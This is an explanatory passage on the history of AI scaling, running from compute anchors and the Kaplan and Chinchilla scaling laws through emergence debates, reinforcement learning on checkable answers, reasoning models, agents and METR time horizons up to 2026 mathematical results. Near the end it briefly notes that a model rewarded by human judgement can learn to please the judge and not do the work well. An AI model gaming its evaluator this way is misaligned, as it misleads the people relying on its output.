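Developers had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by 2022, when Google trained its language model PaLM with 2.5 × 10²⁴, according to Epoch AI. *Slowdown After 2028* puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the unadjusted lifetime anchor, and GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 at possibly 3 × 10²⁶, three hundred times the anchor. It estimates that one site in Abilene, Texas, would have enough chips in 2026 to train a model with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, although a company might not use all of that capacity on one model.

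If 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is right for the brain, a shortage of computing power no longer explains why nobody has raised a child machine. A laboratory that had a program as good at learning as a child could raise it to age 32 with a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4. GPT-4 could not do everything an educated adult can, so the algorithms of 2022 needed much more than one human lifetime of computing to reach that level. Cotra was therefore right to raise the anchor for systems of that kind. This doesn't contradict Byrnes's claim, which was about an algorithm that nobody has found.

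Passing the anchor doesn't show that a model has reached human level. A training run and a childhood can use the same number of operations but teach quite different things, and most of GPT-4's training consisted of predicting text. The brain estimate could also be far off. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a simulation tracking the firing of each neuron would need 10¹⁸ operations per second. If a child machine needed that much, its first 32 years would take 10²⁷ FLOP, about three times the estimate for GPT-4.5.

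## Scaling laws and the first large language models, 2017 to 2022

Cotra had to guess how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, but researchers could already forecast how well a larger network would predict text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) traces this kind of forecasting to a 2017 study by Joel Hestness and others, and to later work at OpenAI.

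The transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, appeared the same year. Elman's recurrent network took in a sentence word by word and had to store everything it needed to remember in one internal state. A transformer keeps the earlier words available, calculates at each position how relevant each one is to the next prediction, and draws most on the relevant ones. It can also process all the positions in a training passage at once, which suits chips that do many operations in parallel.

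### How the error falls

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next, averaged over a text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages. When data and computing power were plentiful, the loss of a model with *N* parameters was close to

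L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. This kind of relationship is called a power law. Kaplan and colleagues found similar ones for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for training compute, with an exponent of 0.050. Such small exponents mean steeply diminishing returns. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 percent, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

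The shape of the network had little effect on its loss. With about the same number of parameters, a 6-layer network came within 3 percent of the loss of a 48-layer one. A developer could therefore train a few small models, draw a line through their losses and estimate the loss of an expensive model before paying to train it.

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain these laws, and they knew the laws had to fail somewhere, because text is partly unpredictable and so the loss can't fall to zero. Their laws for compute and data also contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters and 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) judge in *From AGI to ASI* that scaling laws have predicted improvements very well over a limited range, but also cite cases where simple laws break down.

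Under the scaling laws, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger but train it on only about twice as much data. Model size should grow more even though the loss falls faster with data than with model size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach the same loss.

### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

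OpenAI followed this advice with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) compared it with seven smaller models trained on the same number of tokens. The paper mainly examined whether a model could pick up a task from its prompt.

Until then, developers had usually adapted a language model to a task by training it further on thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues left the parameters unchanged and put examples in the prompt instead. In one test, GPT-3 had to recover a word with stray characters inserted between its letters. It succeeded 8 percent of the time with only an instruction, 45 percent with one solved example added to the prompt, and 67 percent with a hundred.

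Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3 was really learning this task from the prompt, because such puzzles were unlikely to appear in its training data. But a few dozen sentences are too few to learn French from, so the examples in a translation prompt can only show the model which of its existing skills to use. Brown and colleagues left open where most tasks lie between these two cases.

Arithmetic showed how much a model's size could matter. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers without error and got 80 percent of three-digit additions right. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit problems only about half the time and scored below 10 percent on everything harder. Memorization can't explain much of this, because only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test appeared in the training data, and many of GPT-3's mistakes came from failing to carry a one.

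GPT-3 still failed at some things that people find easy. It could not reverse the letters of a word, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. It scored 49 percent, no better than chance, at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues themselves predicted that enlarging models that only predict text was "likely to hit limits". They suggested adding reinforcement learning, human feedback and images.

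### Chinchilla and the balance between size and data

By early 2022 most of the largest language models had been trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to test whether this was a good use of compute. In one experiment they set nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes with each. A model that is too small for its budget has too few parameters to learn everything it could from the data, while one that is too large uses up the budget after too few tokens, so the best size for each budget is in between.

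"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) found that, as compute increases, the best model size and the best number of training tokens grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should increase each by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. The best ratio was roughly 20 tokens per parameter, over ten times GPT-3's.

To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher.

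| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| Average on 62 varied tasks (BIG-bench) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, and so also took much less computation to run. Some of the improvement may have come from a better rule for adjusting parameters in Chinchilla's training program. But in a smaller test, at 10²¹ FLOP, a model trained on the new advice also did better than one trained on Kaplan's.

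Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of Kaplan's error to the training schedule. A training program usually makes smaller adjustments towards the end of a run, which lower the loss further. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule length for every model and read off losses partway through, so training on less data looked less effective than it was. This distorted their estimate of how model size should grow with compute.

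### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The first term is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The second is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for limited data. For Chinchilla this gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

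With ten times the compute, split evenly, the model would have 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens:

1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86

Gopher's figures give a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. Most of the avoidable loss, 0.251, came from too little data. Making the model larger without adding data could have lowered the loss by at most 0.052.

The constants are less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the last exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made things worse. The published formula even implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted Hoffmann's own experiments. The new fit was

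L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

It gives 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.92 with ten times the compute. It also brings the best ratio back to about 20. Schaeffer and colleagues later found that this ratio holds even with considerable errors in the parameter counts.

The two fits give different estimates of how much further scaling can reduce the loss. Chinchilla's loss is 0.25 above the floor in the original fit and only 0.16 above it in the new one. Nobody knows what a model very close to the floor could do, so neither figure is a limit on ability.

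### Why a small fall can matter

A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.86 raises the probability that the model typically gives to the correct token only from about 14 percent to 15.5 percent. But this small average change can hide a large change on a few tokens.

Suppose that one token in fifty depends on a calculation, such as the total at the bottom of a bill. A model that can't add might give the right total a probability of 3 percent, which is a loss of 3.5. If a larger model learns to add, the probability might rise to 90 percent and the loss fall to 0.1. The average loss over all fifty tokens would then fall by 3.4/50, or about 0.07, which is as much as the formula predicts from ten times the compute.

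The same 0.07 could also come from slightly better guesses at every word, with no new skill. A developer therefore can't use the formula to predict which abilities a larger model will have. Kaplan and colleagues compared the problem to economic growth, since a smooth rise in output doesn't show which inventions caused it.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On the 57-subject exam, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. Writing out intermediate steps in maths problems helped only models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, puts the number of identified emergent abilities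 at 137.

The way researchers score a test can produce such jumps. If a model has an independent 50 percent chance of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right, it gets the whole answer right only 3 percent of the time. At 80 percent per digit the figure is 33 percent, and at 95 percent it is 77 percent. As accuracy per digit improves steadily, the score on a test that accepts only perfect answers stays near zero at first and then rises steeply.

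In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that this explains most of the reported cases. They found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities on BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement became smooth. They also made image-recognition networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

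Wei and colleagues had anticipated some of this. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even while the scores stayed flat. They doubted that the lack of partial credit fully explained the jumps, because jumps also appeared in classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. On some tasks, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous scoring.

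The scoring rule accounts for many sudden jumps, but probably not all of them. Even where it does, the jump can matter in practice, because a bookkeeper can't use a total with only four of its five digits correct. A smoother score helps forecasters only if someone has already thought to test for the ability.

The size at which an ability appears also varies between models. A version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with nearly three times as many parameters, had not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and changes in design may explain the difference.

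### The case that scale would be enough

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly made the mistake of building their own knowledge into programs. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, this helped at first, but a more general method that could use more computing power eventually worked better. Sutton reasoned that computing keeps getting cheaper, whereas human knowledge is slow to add and makes programs harder to extend. He recommended search and learning, the two methods that seemed to improve without limit as computing power grew.

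Rodney Brooks, who had led the work on Cog, replied within a week that the winning methods also depended on human ingenuity. People had designed image-recognition networks to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture. The correction is fair, but it only weakens the claim that design doesn't matter. Sutton also didn't discuss in his essay whether text was the right thing to learn from, and he later became a critic of language models.

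The writer Gwern Branwen argued in "The Scaling Hypothesis" (2020) that once researchers have a network design that scales well, they need only train larger versions on more varied data. He thought sophisticated behaviour would follow because it is the easiest way to keep reducing the error. A language model first learns which letters and words are common, then grammar. The remaining errors occur where a good prediction requires facts, logic or an understanding of people's motives. On this view, the last small reductions in error are the hardest to achieve and the most valuable.

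Many researchers found GPT-3 encouraging. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop summary, reports that several participants expected much larger models to be even better at learning new skills from a few examples.

As expected, GPT-3's loss stayed close to Kaplan's trend over another hundredfold increase in compute. GPT-3 failed at comparing a word's meaning in two sentences, and Brown and colleagues suspected this was because it reads text in only one direction. But the largest version of PaLM, which had the same limitation and used about eight times as much training compute, did better than chance. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, which contradicted Kaplan's suggestion that "big models may be more important than big data."

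### The case that it would not

Brenden Lake and colleagues set out one of the main objections before GPT-3 existed, in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They pointed out that a leading program had practised each Atari game for about 924 hours, while the people it competed with had practised for two. They argued that people learn quickly because they start with some grasp of objects and other minds, explain events by their causes, and build new ideas out of familiar parts, and that a network that only finds patterns would need these abilities too.

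In 2021 the program EfficientZero reached human-level scores on the typical Atari game after two hours of play, without built-in knowledge of objects or minds. GPT-3 also learned some tasks from a handful of examples, but only after training on far more text than any person could read. Lake's point about efficiency therefore still holds for pretraining, although a system that learns inefficiently may reach human ability anyway.

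Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of deep learning, argued that language models learn how words go together without forming a reliable picture of the world. In 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who accidentally pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. Marcus thought that more data would not fix such mistakes and that neural networks needed to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. In March 2022 he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall".

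Later models handle stories of this kind easily, and progress continued after 2022. Marcus was right that reliability would improve more slowly than fluency, since language models still produce false statements that sound confident.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an alternative design in his 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He noted that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and attributed this to a "world model", an internal model that predicts what will happen next. His machine would learn its world model largely from video, predicting the important features of a scene instead of every pixel. It would plan by trying out actions in the model before taking them. LeCun thought that breaking everything into tokens suited text but not video, and that language models had no good way to search among possible plans.

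That year he also gave a testable example, saying in an interview that no text-trained model would ever learn that pushing a table moves the object on it, because nobody writes this down. GPT-4 could answer such questions the following year. This refutes the example, but not his claim that learning from video would be more efficient. His complaint about search was stronger, and later reasoning models partly address it by working through alternatives before they reply.

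Mathematics has since provided a much harder test. In 2022 Wei and colleagues listed "challenging math" among the tasks on which even the largest models did no better than chance. Genewein and colleagues list among the AI achievements of 2026 a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down within a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Critics who thought systems built on language models could never do difficult mathematics were wrong. But by then developers had added reinforcement learning and long written reasoning, much as Brown and colleagues had recommended, so this success doesn't show that predicting more text would have been enough.

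## Scaling beyond text prediction, 2023 to 2026

Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with ten times the compute also needs about three times the text, but the supply of human-written text is limited. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers would probably run out of high-quality text before 2026. Their 2024 revision, *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens. It moved the expected date to between 2026 and 2032, partly because training on the same text several times had proved to do little harm.

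At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take

6 × (1.5 × 10¹³) × (3 × 10¹⁴) = 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP

or about ninety times the estimate for GPT-4.5. Text was therefore not yet the main limit in 2024 for a developer who followed the rule. But many developers train a smaller model for longer, because it costs less to run afterwards, and this uses up text at a lower level of compute. Meta trained its smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

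The doubts of late 2024 came from disappointing results. In November the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. OpenAI released Orion three months later as GPT-4.5.

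Many researchers shared these doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, received 475 replies to a survey for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research, and 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67 percent were academics and 19 percent worked in companies. Their answers depended on what each of them counted as a current approach, and by then developers had already begun to scale something other than text prediction.

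### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Developers had used reinforcement learning on language models mainly to make replies more helpful, with rewards based on people's ratings. Ratings are slow to collect, and raters can mistake a confident wrong answer for a right one. For some kinds of problems, a program can check the answers instead, and it can check far more of them. It can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, run tests on code, or verify every step of a formal proof.

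Suppose a pretrained model makes sixteen attempts at a problem and four are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. In one common method, the training program subtracts this average from each score, so the right attempts get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. It then adjusts the parameters to make every token in the right attempts slightly more likely and every token in the wrong ones slightly less likely. It repeats this for a very large number of problems.

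If all sixteen attempts fail or all sixteen succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The model therefore learns only from problems at the edge of its ability, like the curious robots of Oudeyer and colleagues. Pretraining makes the method practical, because a network with random parameters would never produce a correct proof and so never earn a reward.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported applying this kind of training to a pretrained model without first giving it worked examples of reasoning. The model's success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Its answers also grew much longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Attempts that included checking and reworking earlier steps were more likely to end in a right answer, so the training reinforced those behaviors.

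Researchers disagree about how much new ability this training creates. In 2025 a group at Tsinghua University compared several models before and after it. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts the original models solved as many problems or more. Training seemed mostly to have made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. A model that solves a problem in 5 percent of attempts has a 99.4 percent chance of solving it at least once in a hundred. Raising its rate to 60 percent makes its first answer much more likely to be right but hardly changes its chance of succeeding within a hundred attempts. The improvement is still valuable, because a user often can't tell which of a hundred answers is right.

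In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist similarly describes most methods other than pretraining as "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from pretraining (Pachocki, 2026).

### Longer reasoning and tools

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. Before answering, the model wrote out a long chain of intermediate steps, in which it could correct mistakes and switch approaches. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o, an ordinary chatbot model.

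Reasoning takes computation each time somebody uses the model. Writing 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as much computation as writing a 1,000-token answer. Longer reasoning can improve answers without a larger model, but each question costs much more. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, object that longer reasoning has moved most of the energy use from training, which happens once, to inference, where it has no upper limit.

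Agents also use tools. The model writes a command, for example to search the web or run a program. The surrounding software, known as a harness, carries out the command and adds the result to the model's text. The model then writes the next command, and a session can contain hundreds of such steps. Developers can train a model on whole sessions and reward it if, for instance, the program it repaired passes its tests. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining provides knowledge, later training gives the model access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it.

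Agents have become more capable and faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took roughly 75 minutes.

Long sessions bring back the problem of Cotra's horizon length, since hours of work may produce only one reward. But a pretrained model can already do many of the steps, so it does not have to learn a whole project from that one reward. Karnofsky had raised this possibility with his example of an essay written one sentence at a time.

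### What pretraining and reinforcement learning each added

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that help separate the two. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models' pretraining loss with their scores on an index of capabilities. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) gives these figures from his article.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
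|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o from stronger pretraining, while o3 gained 22 with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Because o3 used both reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, the table can't separate their effects. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 with nearly the same loss.

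Pachocki's article of 22 November 2026 gave losses for OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training, so they can't be compared with Chinchilla's loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. When the loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76, the probability that the model typically gives to the correct token rises from 40 to 47 percent.

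Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out nearly three years apart. He concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, came after pretraining. The late-2024 reports were therefore right about a slowdown in pretraining at OpenAI, but wrong if they implied that models would stop improving.

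Pretraining progress then sped up again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the old rate, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. Another concern is that the figures don't correct for a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it divides text into tokens. That change could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it can't by itself explain a bend in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is probably real.

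This revival matters because reinforcement learning cannot keep growing as fast as it did at first. The first reasoning models used little compute for it, so developers could multiply the amount quickly. By July 2025, xAI presented Grok 4 as having used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Raising reinforcement learning's share of the compute budget from 1 to 50 percent gives a fiftyfold increase, but a developer can do that only once. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that much larger reinforcement-learning runs had produced no very large jumps.

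### Where the growth in effective compute came from

OpenAI published its losses by date but not the compute used for each model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop in 2026 came from larger runs and how much from better algorithms. For the field as a whole, Genewein and colleagues estimate three sources of growth in effective compute. The factors multiply, so the shares below are based on their logarithms.

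| Source | Growth per year | Share if algorithms improve 3× | Share if algorithms improve 6× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.5× | 17% | 13% |
| More spending | 2.5× | 38% | 29% |
| Better algorithms | 3× to 6× | 45% | 58% |
| All three | 11× to 22× | 100% | 100% |

Genewein and colleagues round the lower total down to tenfold growth a year. Hardware and spending together account for about fourfold growth a year, which matches the growth of the largest training runs over the past decade. Genewein and colleagues measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and attribute most of it to many small changes instead of a few breakthroughs. The low figure comes from image recognition and language tasks, and the high one from a comparison across many benchmarks. An earlier study cited in *Algorithmic progress in language models* also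 found that algorithms and hardware had contributed about equally.

Anthropic puts more weight on algorithms. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated capability growth in recent years. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is at most five times the estimate for GPT-4 and a third of what GPT-4.5 may have used.

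The limit includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. A reply there by Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Even so, the figure shows how far efficiency can stretch a budget. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, then three years of progress make 10²⁶ FLOP worth

6³ × 10²⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP

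with the original methods. No company had carried out a training run of that size by 2026. (The sum assumes that the gains apply equally at every scale, which nobody has tested that far.)

Larger training runs account for less of the recent progress than most outside observers thought. But compute also contributes indirectly, because more hardware lets researchers run more of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Many of these experiments use small models, and researchers extrapolate the results with scaling laws. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. In that case, limits on power, chips and money would slow progress less than if it depended entirely on larger runs.

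### Is this still scaling?

From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's models improved a great deal while their pretraining loss barely moved. This gives little support to the claim that predicting more text would be enough for human-level AI, and Brown and colleagues were right to warn about the limits of text prediction.

Sutton's claim was broader, since it covered any general method of search or learning that improves with computing power. Reinforcement learning and reasoning that tries several approaches before answering both fit that description. Developers applied both to the same transformer networks and then increased the compute, so on this reading they were still following the scaling route.

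Critics can reply that if every successful change counts as scaling, no result could show that scaling was not enough. One fair test is whether developers had to write knowledge of each subject into their programs, as Simon and Newell did. Developers mostly did not, since much the same training method works for algebra, programming and operating a computer. People still had to collect the problems and write the checkers, and Anthropic's figures suggest that the improvements they made to the algorithms mattered more than larger training runs. Brooks had made a similar point in reply to Sutton. The period is therefore best described as a success for general learning methods, helped by both computing power and a great deal of research.

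### Longer tasks and higher scores

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on software and research tasks and run a model on the same tasks. They fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80 percent horizon in the same way.

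| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |

The first row comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), in which METR introduced the measure. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and the 50 percent horizons in the last two rows come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR published the 80 percent figure for Opus 4.5 when it tested the model in November 2025.

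From early 2025 to early 2026 the 50 percent horizon grew about fourteenfold, doubling roughly every three months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports a long-run trend of one doubling every seven months. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But even 5.3 hours would mean a doubling about every four months. METR also changed its task set in January 2026, so the comparison is approximate.

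Reliability improved more slowly. In 2025 the 50 percent horizon more than tripled between o3 and Opus 4.5, while the 80 percent horizon rose only from 20 to 27 minutes. GPT-5's 50 and 80 percent horizons imply a 95 percent horizon of only about four minutes, if the fitted curve holds at high success rates. The longer 50 percent horizon therefore helps users who can check the output and try again much more than those who need the first answer to be right.

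Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for an AI hardly changes between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have made some earlier progress look faster than it was, but it doesn't explain the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already past that range.

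By 2026 models were becoming too capable for the test. METR acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that even the enlarged set had relatively few tasks hard enough for the latest models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) described capabilities as rising fast and getting harder to measure. Cotra had predicted in January 2026 that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March this already felt "much too conservative" to her. One job cited by Genewein and colleagues, translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, was well beyond the test's longest tasks.

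The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it doesn't rely on a single set of tasks. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best score nearly doubled from April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, again apparently because of reasoning models.

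At 14 points a year, the best score would have been about 167 by November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 that month, according to *The Epoch Brief*. The index is a better guide to the direction of progress than to its practical value, since ten points near the top may not bring as much useful ability as ten lower down.

### From set problems to open ones

FrontierMath, also from Epoch AI, is a set of hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Its most difficult part, Tier 4, is at research level. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reports that the best score was about 5 percent when Epoch added this tier in July 2025. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on a revised version, by OpenAI's figures, and the test could no longer distinguish between the best models.

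Every problem in such a test already has a known answer. In autumn 2026 AI systems began to settle major open questions. Besides the Navier–Stokes result, Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by both OpenAI and Anthropic. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of setting yes-or-no variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of them. Trying every setting of 100 variables would take about 10³⁰ steps. Faster methods existed, but their worst-case running time still multiplied by some fixed factor with each added variable, which was unavoidable according to the hypothesis. The new algorithm avoids this because the exponent in its running time grows more slowly than the number of variables.

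Anthropic says an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October without human input. OpenAI's refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Genewein and colleagues also cite an AI-generated Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which is roughly that quantum computers offer no enormous speed-up on most inputs to problems without special structure. In another case, a single batch produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts.

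Memorization can't explain these results, because there was no solution to memorize. The results also resolve part of the doubt that the Tsinghua experiments raised. Even if reinforcement learning only makes rare successes common, those successes can include discoveries that no person had made.

### Which sceptical predictions failed

The prediction that most clearly failed was that progress would stall once larger pretraining runs brought smaller gains. Capabilities rose faster after 2024 than before, and the gains from pretraining recovered. A shortage of human text has not stopped progress either. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, and Genewein and colleagues think data from simulations and real-world interaction may overcome the shortage relatively smoothly.

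The 76 percent in the AAAI survey made a different prediction, about AGI, which a proof in complexity theory doesn't refute. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on a set of the organization's real work tasks. The proofs don't answer Lake's objection about efficiency, since the models behind them were trained on far more text than any mathematician has read. They also don't show that a model can keep learning after its release.

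Belova and colleagues also argue that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, which already have exact rules and concepts, and that the approach generalizes poorly elsewhere. Most of the best evidence does come from work that a program can check. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 and called it a substantial step above its predecessor "on verifiable tasks". In law, management or history, the reward has to depend on somebody's judgement, and a model can learn to please the judge instead of doing the work well. The broader rise in the Epoch index suggests that some skills carry over, but an index built from benchmarks also favours questions that are easy to mark.

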